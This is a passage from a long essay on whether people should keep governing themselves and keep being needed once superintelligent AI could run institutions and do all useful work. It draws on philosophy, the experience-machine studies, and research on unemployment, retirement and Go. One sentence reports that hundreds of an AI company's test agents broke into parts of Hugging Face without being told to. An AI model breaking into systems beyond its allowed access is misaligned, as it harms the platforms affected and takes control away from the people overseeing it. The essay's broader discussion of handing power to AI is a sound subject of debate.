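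In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen also distinguished between a person's aims being achieved and her helping to achieve them. If she wants famine to end, the first requires only that it ends, while the second requires that she played a part. A benevolent AI could achieve many of people's aims, but would leave them little opportunity to help. With famine, that loss seems worth accepting, since a campaigner who wanted the hunger to last until she could end it herself would have forgotten why ending it mattered.

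However, people can achieve some aims only by acting themselves. Sen often points out that a man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has chosen not to eat. Similarly, an AI might give a country exactly the laws its citizens would have voted for, but this would not fulfill a wish to govern themselves, because the citizens would not have made the laws.

### Aims that take shape through taking part

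The argument so far assumes that people already have wishes for an AI to carry out. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption for a large class of tasks. It gives three reasons humans might keep taking part in work that AI can do. People may contribute abilities that the AI lacks, though this reason weakens as AI improves. They may value taking part, as a student does when working through a proof to learn. Or the goal of the work may not fully exist until people have taken part in it. The paper calls this third possibility *target emergence*, where a "target" is whatever standard determines what counts as success.

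Their main example is a user who asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several versions, she realises that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The early pictures may have been exactly what she asked for, but they changed what she was asking for. In an ordinary optimisation problem the target *G* stays fixed while the attempts improve. With target emergence,

*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ),

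where *H*ₜ is the whole history of the interaction up to round *t*, including the drafts and people's reactions to them, and Φ is the process that turns this history into the next target. The next target therefore may not be recoverable from the first one alone.

The change varies in depth. A target may be *revealed*, when someone had a clear wish but lacked the words for it, or *refined*, when a vague wish becomes more specific. At the deepest level it is *constituted*, as when a designer who wanted something elegant ends up wanting something that disabled people can use.

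Fourati and colleagues give two replies to the objection that an AI good enough at prediction could skip all this and draw the café at once. The first is that small errors accumulate over a long exchange. An AI that predicted each round correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get twenty rounds in a row right only about 36 per cent of the time. This reply is weak, because a near miss might be good enough and the objection assumes an extremely competent AI. The second, more interesting reply is that the user might reject a correctly predicted café because she had not yet made the comparisons that would have led her to prefer it. The AI could try to persuade her, but that assumes her preferences would eventually have settled, and some inquiries never settle.

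The paper is about tasks such as design and scientific research, but politics may be an even better example. The residents of a town might start by arguing over the route of a bypass and, after two years of meetings, decide that they want fewer cars. Nobody held this view at the start, and some accept it only because they heard a neighbour describe crossing the road with a pushchair. If an AI had closed the streets to traffic on the first day, it would have imposed a policy that the residents did not yet want. Treating government as a service overlooks this, because it assumes that citizens already know what they want.

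Fourati and colleagues say they are not arguing against automation. People don't discover new goals through tasks like converting units, and sometimes the goal is already clear, as it usually is when a patient wants a tumour removed. Their argument also leaves people with a fairly small role. A customer choosing between pictures takes part without being the main actor, and an AI that decides which pictures to show her strongly influences what she ends up wanting. Even so, if Fourati and colleagues are right, a benevolent AI would have a reason to let people argue about their goals and wait for the result, however well it could guess what they would say.

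### "Superhuman" as a measure of humans

People may give up too much if they misjudge what they would lose. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling AI "superhuman" encourages this mistake. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Few people would call a crane a superhuman builder just because it lifts more than any human can.

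Vallor's complaint also applies to the usual definition of superintelligence, which mentions only performance at tasks. If people measure themselves only by tasks completed, a machine that completes more of them looks like a better version of a person, and handing control to it looks like promoting the best candidate. Vallor would say that measuring output leaves out part of what makes a good judge, such as understanding what it is like to lose a child or go to prison.

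AI can do far more now than it could in 2024, so Vallor's descriptions of its limits are not a good reason for comfort. Her objection to the measure doesn't depend on those limits, but it does depend partly on her claim that AI systems are "dark inside", with no experience at all. If a future AI were conscious and compassionate, much of the contrast between humans and AI would disappear. Even if no AI ever is, a defendant might prefer a fair verdict from a machine with no feelings to an unfair one from a judge who understands him. Vallor gives people a reason to value human judgement more highly, but she doesn't show that they should always follow it.

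### Whether displacement is inevitable

Dean Ball thinks that people in the AI industry have accepted human displacement without deciding that it is good. He told his Harvard audience that the silent consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", The Harvard Crimson reported. His diagnosis matters to the case for self-government, though it isn't an argument for it, because people seldom look for alternatives to something they regard as certain. In the published version of the talk, Ball adds that AI policy tends to be made in response to one emergency after another, which leaves little time to ask where it is leading.

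Teslo found the same resignation in San Francisco, where the employee who saw no alternative to rule by AI sounded as if someone else had already settled the matter. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo also says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they cannot stop themselves. She thinks AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because earlier technologies were supposed to increase human agency and AI's makers now openly aim to reduce it. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that the most successful organisations for decades have been those that committed to the future of machines. Even if that is true, it explains why people go along with displacement but does not show that they should.

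Ball's evidence against inevitability is that displacement has been slower than forecast. Someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is a fair point about the forecasts, but the displacement may still happen. Ball concedes that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to "go out the window".

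Ball's positive case for human self-government is about power. In August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) argued that rulers have always depended on willing taxpayers and soldiers. If data centres supplied the revenue and machines did the fighting, rulers would not need to bargain with the public, even if elections continued. Written guarantees would not be enough to protect the public, as James Madison warned when he called such guarantees "parchment barriers".

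Ball does not want to spread power as widely as possible, since that might let any malicious person harm millions. He wants a balance in which no company or small group can dominate the rest. Several of the principles he proposes would keep institutions in human hands:

- Human political, social and economic institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today.
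- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
- When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' property or physical safety, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation.
- Some serious risks require collective action, but it should be as narrow and modest as possible.

The third principle addresses practical problems like the one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. The principles are still more specific about what to preserve than about how to preserve it, and it is unclear whether they would hold under competition. Ball's employer is also trying to automate AI research, which makes it harder for human institutions to keep their leading role.

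His argument about bargaining power is mainly protective, so a perfectly benevolent AI would remove most of its force. But people are much more likely to face an AI that serves a particular government or company than one known to be perfect, and in those conditions bargaining power may be the best reason to keep humans necessary.

### Consent and permanent losers

Teslo's objection about consent applies even if whoever takes over is benevolent, just as a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him even if the operation goes perfectly. A referendum might answer the objection, at least for those who voted yes, but Mill would have disagreed. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because freedom does not include being "free not to be free". A permanent handover would also bind the minority who voted no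 and everyone born later. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can amend them.

Zhou writes, "I do not consent." He had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI, but joined in because his daughter was about to be born and he did not want her to grow up in a future someone else had designed.

His main argument challenges the idea of a perfectly benevolent AI. He thinks every person, and every society, is a coalition of wills struggling for control. A man may want to be at home with his children and also want to be famous, and no fact about him settles which is his true wish. If so, nobody has a single coherent will that an AI could discover and carry out. An AI that arranged the world would have to favour some wills over others, and if the arrangement were permanent, the losers could never reverse it. In ordinary politics, shopkeepers in a town that bans Sunday trading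 can keep trying to change the rule, and the town may allow it ten years later.

This is a strong objection to any plan to fix one ideal in place, but Zhou overstates it when he says that permanent losers are right to reject their disempowerment. The abolition of slavery should be permanent, and slaveholders were not right to reject their loss of power. A benevolent AI might also leave most quarrels open and act only as a referee. Zhou could answer that a referee nobody can overrule would still decide which quarrels to leave open, which is also Pettit's objection.

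Zhou also describes a loss that is already happening, though no one has taken power. He keeps recognising Claude's style in slides, emails and videos by people who presumably had styles of their own. Because he spent years developing a distinctive voice, Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him as the author of unpublished work, or of as few as ten or twelve messages. These are one writer's impressions, but they fit Mill's fear fairly well. Each person who lets Claude write a presentation gets a competent one, but may lose some of the practice that would have given her something distinctive to say.

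### What self-government costs

Most people do not govern themselves now, though defenders of self-government can make it sound as if everyone does. According to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research organisation that measures democracy, 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Even in democracies, individuals have very little influence. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in 2012 that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Since individuals have so little political power, an AI could hardly take much from them.

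This weakens the appeal to individual agency. It also weakens Mill's argument, because most citizens of large countries already have little practical reason to think about public affairs. But an electorate can remove a government even though no single voter can, and handover would take away that collective power too. Pettit's objection is unaffected, since he would say that people under autocracies are already dominated and should have more power. They may not get it, however. For a prisoner in a North Korean labour camp, a benevolent AI would replace a cruel master with a kind one, and it would be strange to ask him to refuse that to protect a freedom he has never had.

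People also routinely delegate to experts. Passengers do not vote on how to land the plane, and Mowshowitz notes that his AI coding session is making decisions for him as he writes. These examples are a good answer to the critics, quoted by Mills, who suggest that letting AI make any decisions is a step towards giving up free will. They do not justify a permanent handover, because passengers, like the plumber's customers, can choose someone else next time. They also do not answer the argument from target emergence, because a pilot's skill is useful only once the passengers have decided where to go.

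Avoidable deaths are a much harder problem for defenders of human self-government. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If an AI could govern well enough to prevent deaths like these, the defenders would have to explain to the parents why human government was worth their children's lives. Ball writes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would justify sacrificing long-run individual autonomy. Many people have accepted great hardship for their own independence, and the British politician Henry Campbell-Bannerman said in 1905 that good government could never replace government by the people themselves. But "no amount" is too strong when those harmed would include children who die before they are old enough to vote.

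Self-government may do much less harm than it seems to, however. A self-governing people could use an AI's malaria vaccine without making the AI its ruler. Compared with rule by an AI that people cannot overrule, self-government does harm only when people reject the AI's good advice. That harm might be modest for vaccines and famine relief, but it could be enormous in war, because a few leaders who ignored good advice about nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon.

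A night-watchman AI that only prevented such wars would leave people free to make their own laws and argue about their goals. Mill would have had little reason to worry about their characters, and the town could still spend two years discussing its bypass. Pettit and Sparrow would still object, because nobody could stop the AI if it decided to do more. If people knew the AI was perfectly benevolent, that objection alone would seem a poor reason to risk a nuclear war. Otherwise, they would also have to ask what else it might do with the power to disarm every government on Earth.

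## Do people need their actions to matter?

People can affect what happens by voting, but most spend far more of their lives on jobs, children and their own projects. Bostrom and Danaher think people could live very well even if nothing depended on what they did. Hurka thinks they would lose something of real value, and Keynes feared they would have a nervous breakdown. These are partly claims about what people are like, so evidence can help decide between them.

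Whether people want their actions to matter is a separate question from whether their lives go worse when their actions don't. Someone who longs to be famous may be no happier after becoming so. A person who never misses having an effect on the world may still, on an objective-list theory, lack something good. Happiness surveys cannot detect that lack, which is one reason philosophers also ask people to compare imaginary lives.

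### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, without knowing they were there, and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. If they are right to refuse, hedonism is false, because life in the machine would contain more pleasure than almost any real life.

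Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into an experience machine because they want to do things, not just seem to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that humans did not make. A world in which machines do all the useful work can satisfy most of this. A woman who climbs a mountain beside a cable car really climbs it, can be brave or cowardly on the way up, and is on rock that nobody designed. Her life is real but has few consequences, so Nozick's argument against unreal lives doesn't show that hers is bad.

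A person's actions can also have large consequences even when they have little contact with reality. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy commands a fleet that wipes out an alien species while believing he is playing a battle simulation.

Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world whatever results a person wanted. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* suggests combining the two machines. Someone could use the result machine to produce a cure for the common cold, then plug into the experience machine and enjoy the feeling of having discovered it. Anyone who thinks something would still be missing must think it matters that she did not find the cure herself.

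For people living alongside it, a superintelligence would be much like Nozick's result machine, which produces any result you would have produced yourself. An immunologist could still do real immunology, but the cure would arrive whether she did or not. Nozick concluded that we may want to live our own lives in contact with reality, and that "this, machines cannot do for us". The immunologist could still live that way, but whether there was a cure would no longer depend on her, and Nozick's thought experiments don't show how much making that difference is worth.

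### Whether people really prefer reality

Nozick reported his own reaction and assumed that others would share it. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested one explanation for that reaction by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that a man comes to their door and explains that, because of a mistake, their whole lives so far have been a computer program. The man then asks whether they want to be unplugged.

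De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent chose reality. He told another group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and only 13 per cent wanted to leave the machine. He told a third group that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and only half chose to leave. Leaving should have been an easy choice for this group if people cared mainly about reality.

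De Brigard's explanation was *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers connects this bias with the finding that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one set of experiments, researchers gave students a mug or a chocolate bar at random and let them swap. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although roughly half should have received the item they liked less. Nozick's readers may similarly refuse the machine because they would have to give up the lives they know.

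De Brigard's samples were small, with only 24 students in the prison group. His reversal also makes the machine the status quo, so it may bias people in the machine's favour. Weijers tried to remove the bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of 79 students given Nozick's original story, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Other students read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside his family and everyone else, and 54.5 per cent of 77 students chose the machine.

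Status quo bias does not explain the whole change. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers divided the difference of 40 percentage points into three parts. Asking about a stranger accounted for 12 points, splitting Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality for 12, and removing distractions from Nozick's story for 16. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who had refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down.

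Basil Smith, another critic of the experiments, argued in 2011 that the people who stayed put were not irrational, because changing worlds would have meant losing their friends and families. Weijers's later results support him. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. When Weijers told another 101 that everyone close to them had already gone into separate machines, 68 per cent thought so. Part of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be attachment to particular people.

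Boris's choice also favours the machine because the machine offers him much more pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made both of Boris's possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but little evidence of how much, since Boris did not have to give up any happiness to choose reality.

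Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered people pills as well as a machine. Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, reports that about 70 per cent refused the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar pleasures while they stayed in the world. A pill that made them more capable without changing how they saw reality appealed to 89 per cent. People apparently like the idea of being able to do more, but Hindriks and Douven did not ask whether they would still want greater abilities if nothing depended on using them.

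In all these experiments, life in the machine is both unreal and without effect on anyone outside, so when someone rejects it we cannot tell which of these she minds. De Brigard still thinks reality matters less than philosophers suppose, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life have real effects on one another, so even if he is right about reality, it doesn't follow that consequences matter less than philosophers suppose.

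### Achievement when the result is free

A theory of achievement may help specify more exactly what the immunologist would lose. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace may be an achievement for a man with one arm. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, because it isn't difficult for anyone. The competence requirement rules out hopelessly confused efforts but allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin. According to a review of her book *Achievement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, competence means roughly knowing what you are doing, and Bradford measures difficulty by effort.

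An achievement can be valuable even if its product is not. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great by getting there. Bradford argues that achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and reason, two central human capacities that it is good for us to exercise well. Part of her evidence is that people bake bread and brew beer in their free time when they could easily buy better, which they would be unlikely to do if difficulty had no appeal.

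On this account, superintelligence need not end achievement, since a hard climb would still be hard. But Bradford also thinks a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable. She considers the objection that, if difficulty is good, we should wash all our clothes by hand with a washboard. She replies that there are better things to achieve, such as raising a family or succeeding in a career. Some of those are better partly because of what they produce. If machines supplied the products anyway, there would be less reason to prefer those achievements to washing clothes by hand.

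The reviewer also raises the problem of a poet who writes superb short poems effortlessly, in bursts of inspiration. Bradford can say that most people would find such poems hard to write, but the poet herself still hasn't exercised her will, which was supposed to explain the value. The same problem applies to the hope that enhanced humans could keep up with machines, because if enhancement made discovery effortless, people might matter again but achieve less by Bradford's measure.

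At work, the loss may begin well before machines do everything. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps", good results for which no human deserves much credit. They judge an achievement by how valuable its result is, how much the result was due to the person rather than luck, how much she put into it, and how freely she did so. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may work hard all day, but he makes few of the decisions that get the parcels out. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, achieved a great deal, but they did not find its winning moves.

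Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that the thesis is ambiguous, and that its weak version is only that automation may create such gaps. A gap in one place is compatible with new achievements elsewhere, as when a designer who no longer has to draw every part can attempt a more ambitious building. This reply works while machines need direction, but less well once they are also better at choosing what to build. However, complete automation would improve one of the four conditions, because people who didn't need wages would take up difficult projects only if they wanted to.

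Workers already seem to care whether a task has consequences. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, and collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks. They measured how pointless each task felt with five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." When a task felt one standard deviation more pointless, the worker's wish to have AI do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale.

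That statement is almost a definition of human obviation, and in a world run by machines it would be true of nearly every task. But the workers were rating duties that an employer had set them, and they did not say they would want to give up everything in such a world. Many people who sing in a choir would happily agree that nothing important would change if they stopped.

### People who lost their work

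The most famous study of people without work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on one textile factory, which closed during 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied the village in the winter of 1931, when about three quarters of its families had nobody in regular work. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, asked people to write down how they spent their days, and timed them as they walked down the main street.

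The villagers had more free time than ever but did less. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly and stopped often, and many could barely account for their days. One man could say nothing about his late morning except that noon had come. Women walked faster. They had lost their wages too, but their households still needed them, so the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

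This contrast between men and women is the study's best evidence that being needed matters. But Marienthal was also desperately poor. Benefits were a fraction of the old wages and eventually ran out, and a family whose cat disappeared assumed somebody had eaten it. Families the researchers classed as unbroken had nearly twice as much money per head as those classed as apathetic. In a rich world without work, nobody would be hungry, and men like those in Marienthal would have things to do besides worry.

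Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, a social position, and a reason to be active. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) gives a similar list and argues that a society without work would have to replace each function separately. A choir can supply a timetable and company, but it is less clear what could supply a shared purpose if machines had already achieved every goal people shared.

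Large modern studies confirm that unemployment harms mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 16 per cent of those in work. The harm was greater in countries that were poorer, more unequal or had weaker unemployment benefits. Studies that followed people over time found that their mental health worsened when they lost a job and improved when they found one, so the lower employment rate of unhappy people can't explain the whole difference.

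Much of the harm of unemployment comes from being out of work while others have jobs. Using British data, the economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt people less if many others in their region, or their own partners, were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after and their days hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. Apparently, no longer being expected to work helped the unemployed a great deal.

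In a world where nobody was needed, that stigma and the daily comparison with employed neighbours would vanish, so we should expect people to do much better than the unemployed do now. An earlier study by Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues also supports this. They asked several hundred employed and unemployed Germans to recount the previous day episode by episode. The unemployed were much less satisfied with life as a whole, but on average their days felt about as pleasant as those of the employed, because they spent fewer hours on activities people dislike, such as working and commuting. A hedonist could take this as good news, but someone who trusts how people judge their own lives would want to know how far those judgments depend on the stigma.

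Reshmaan Hussam and three colleagues tested whether work improves well-being apart from the pay it brings. They divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where there was very little paid work, into three groups. One group received a simple paid job collecting information, another received the same money without the job, and the third received neither. The job improved mental well-being far more than the money alone. When asked, 66 per cent of the workers said they were willing to carry on for a while without pay.

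This is stronger evidence than Marienthal because income was equal, and stigma is a less likely explanation when most of the refugees' neighbours had no job. But the job also got people out of their shelters, gave them something to do, and was scarce enough to bring status. The experiment shows that these things together are worth a lot to people with almost nothing else to fill their days. It cannot show whether it would have mattered to them if the information they collected had been useless.

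People may not need much work to get these benefits. A 2019 study led by Daiga Kamerāde followed about 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30 per cent. Longer hours brought no additional benefit. These were jobs that employers were willing to pay for, though, so it is unclear whether eight hours of voluntary activity would do as well in a society without such jobs.

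### Windfalls, cash and retirement

Lottery winners lose the need to work but, unlike most unemployed people, have not lost a job they wanted to keep. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draws. Because chance decided who won how much, they could compare people who had bought similar tickets. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

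Most of the winners kept jobs that somebody needed done. Earlier research on Swedish lotteries by Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and Matthew Notowidigdo found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won the equivalent of $100,000 might earn about $1,100 less each year. The winners' contentment therefore shows that money is pleasant, but it is weak evidence of how people would feel if they were unnecessary. They also enjoyed being richer than their neighbours. If machines made everyone equally rich, that pleasure would disappear, and so would the stigma of unemployment.

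OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a trial of unconditional cash payments in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. According to Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, the larger payments led people to work one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and they spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but by the second year the two groups looked the same again.

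The trial is informative about small reductions in work, but it provides almost no evidence about a life in which work is never needed. Some people have read it as a warning that free money does not make anyone happy for long. But $1,000 a month is not enough to live on, and the recipients knew that it would stop, so they would have been foolish to give up their careers. They also still lived among people who expected them to work.

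Retirement is a closer comparison, since it is permanent and respectable, and most people of the same age have retired too. In a 2021 study of 8,113 Americans, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans found that retirement substantially increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had disliked their jobs. People who choose to retire may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used the ages at which pensions become available to estimate the effect of retirement itself.

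The effects of retirement on health are less consistent. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at 62, the age at which many first claim a state pension and stop working. A Dutch study found that male civil servants who took early retirement were less likely to die over the next five years. The effect probably depends heavily on the job people leave and what they do afterwards.

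Retirees are the best evidence that people can flourish without an economic role when there is no stigma in lacking one. But most retirees can look back on decades of work and regard their leisure as earned. Many still look after grandchildren or a sick spouse, or run the village hall. A child born into a world where people had never been needed would have no working life to look back on, and perhaps nobody to look after.

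In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin told residents on one floor of an American nursing home that they were responsible for their own lives there, and gave each a plant to look after. They told residents on another floor that the staff would take good care of them, and nurses watered those residents' plants. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, and 13 of the 44 in the second. The numbers are small, the two floors may have differed in other ways, and a published correction weakened the statistical result. If the effect was real, though, people may need much less than a role in history, perhaps only small responsibilities such as caring for a plant.

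### Chess and Go after the machines

Human chess has thrived even though machines have been better at it for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player had a computer's help, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament of this kind against grandmasters. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner has almost nothing to add. Even so, Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022.

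Stronger Go programs have made human players better. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and their new moves were better than before. So people who are no longer the best at something need not become passive or merely copy the machine.

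Lee drew a different lesson. He had won 18 world titles, and he won one of his five games against AlphaGo with a move that almost nobody had foreseen. In November 2019 he retired at 36, saying that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity he could not defeat. He has since said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art that two people make together, and he found it hard to see it that way once a machine could provide the answers.

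Few people had as much to lose as Lee. An amateur who has always lost to stronger players has little reason to care that the strongest is now a computer. Lee's reaction suggests that being made unnecessary would be hardest on people who have built their lives around reaching the frontier of a field. But it is poor evidence of how anyone would feel about being unnecessary, because Lee lost his supremacy in a game where nothing outside it ever depended on a move. For the same reason, the contentment of chess players who still play is poor evidence that surgeons would be content to carry on if patients no longer needed them.

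### When machines make the discoveries

Coming second to a machine matters much more in research than in games. A chess player who beats her neighbour has still won, even if many computers could beat them both. But if a mathematician proves a theorem that a machine proved last year, she has learned something without discovering it. This became a practical matter in 2026, when AI systems settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

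The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that his profession's real product is human understanding, and that theorems are valuable mainly as a means to it. He gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Few seriously doubted the result, but mathematicians were dissatisfied because they still did not understand why it was true. If Thurston is right, a machine's proof leaves mathematicians with the most important part of their work still to do, because nobody else can understand the theorem for them.

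This is a good reason for people to go on studying mathematics, but they would do so as students taught by machines, which might also explain their proofs better than any professor. Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has asked how mathematicians would decide what is valuable once machines could do much of the proving. At present they greatly admire the solution of a problem that no one else could solve. If machines could solve every problem, mathematicians would need another standard, perhaps beauty or depth.

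Some scientists oppose automating research because doing it gives people's lives meaning. NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* notes the concerns of Julian Togelius, an NYU professor who has spent his career on AI and games. He explained them in a December 2025 blog post, *Please, don't automate science!* At an AI conference, he had listened to a panel discuss how to replace humans at every stage of research, and he stood up and told the speakers that what they were doing was evil. He said that the room was full of young people who loved research, and that the panel was planning to take away an activity that gave their lives meaning.

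Togelius is surely right about what many researchers would lose. But a patient with pancreatic cancer has a much stronger claim to a cure than a graduate student has to the pleasure of finding it. A society could still reserve for people the sciences where nobody is waiting for the answer, but these would be hard to identify, since a result in pure mathematics may matter to medicine fifty years later.

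*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* makes a different case for keeping people involved. It argues that science has no value in itself, since a tree has no interest in climate research, and that discoveries matter only in light of what humans need and care about. That is a reason for humans to have a say in what science is for, but not for them to carry it out, because a patient who cares about a cure will value it whoever finds it.

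The late philosopher Paul Humphreys foresaw a more complete loss. As the Aeon essay *More-than-human science* explains, he called the present arrangement, in which scientists hand parts of their work to computers, the "hybrid scenario". In his "automated scenario", computers take over science completely, and humans are no longer needed even for theorising. Machines might pursue questions that no human would think to ask, and learn things that human brains cannot grasp.

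Thurston's consolation would then fail, because there would be nothing for people to understand, however long they studied. Ted Chiang described such a world in a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. Human scientists in it no longer do original research, and instead try to interpret the work of enhanced "metahumans" or reverse-engineer their inventions. The narrator thinks this is still worth doing, and a reader may agree, but the work has become more like archaeology than physics. Unlike anything Nozick's machine could offer, though, it would be real work on a real subject.

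### A test that nobody has run

The evidence counts against the most pessimistic predictions. People suffer badly when they lose their jobs, but much of that suffering comes from poverty, stigma, empty days and isolation. A rich society in which nobody worked could avoid the poverty and stigma and reduce the other two. Retirement does not usually destroy people's sense of purpose. But the evidence doesn't establish the optimistic view either, because everyone in these studies lived in a world where people were still needed, and nearly all of them could find someone who needed them in particular.

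No study has changed whether an action matters while keeping everything else the same. The closest is a small Lego experiment that Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec published in 2008. They paid people a little less for each successive model they built. For some, the finished models collected on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each model apart in front of them while they built the next. The first group built 10.6 models on average and the second 7.2, although the pay rates were the same and nobody had any use for the models. Visibly futile work evidently discourages people. But the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to machines that outperform them without undoing their work, or how they would feel over a lifetime rather than an hour.

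An inexpensive first step would be to rewrite the story of Boris so that both of his possible lives are real, equally happy and equally full of friends. In one, a town depends on his work as an engineer. In the other, he does the same work just as well, but machines would have kept the town running without him. If most people thought the two lives equally good for Boris, that would seriously weaken the claim that we need to matter. If they preferred the first, researchers could make the second life gradually happier and see how much extra happiness it took to change their minds.

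A longer experiment could build on the one in Bangladesh. Two groups would do the same work for the same pay over several years, with the members of each group working together. One group's results would go to people who relied on them, while the other group would know from the start that a machine had already produced identical results. The researchers would have to assign whole villages to one group or the other, so that people whose work wasn't needed would not compare themselves with neighbours whose work was. They should record both how people feel during the day and how they judge their lives, since the German study suggests that these can differ. At the end, they should ask who wants to carry on unpaid.

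Even this would test only adults who had grown up expecting to be useful. Amodei's hunter-gatherers might have been miserable in an office, even if their grandchildren came to like working in one. To find out whether people who had never been needed would feel the lack of being needed, researchers would have to follow them from childhood.

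## What becomes of relationships when people need each other less

Children who grew up without being needed would also need few other people. Machines would teach them, nurse them through illness and listen to their troubles. They could see each other as much as they liked, but they might not meet very often, because much of the contact people have now is unplanned.

### Contact as a by-product of need

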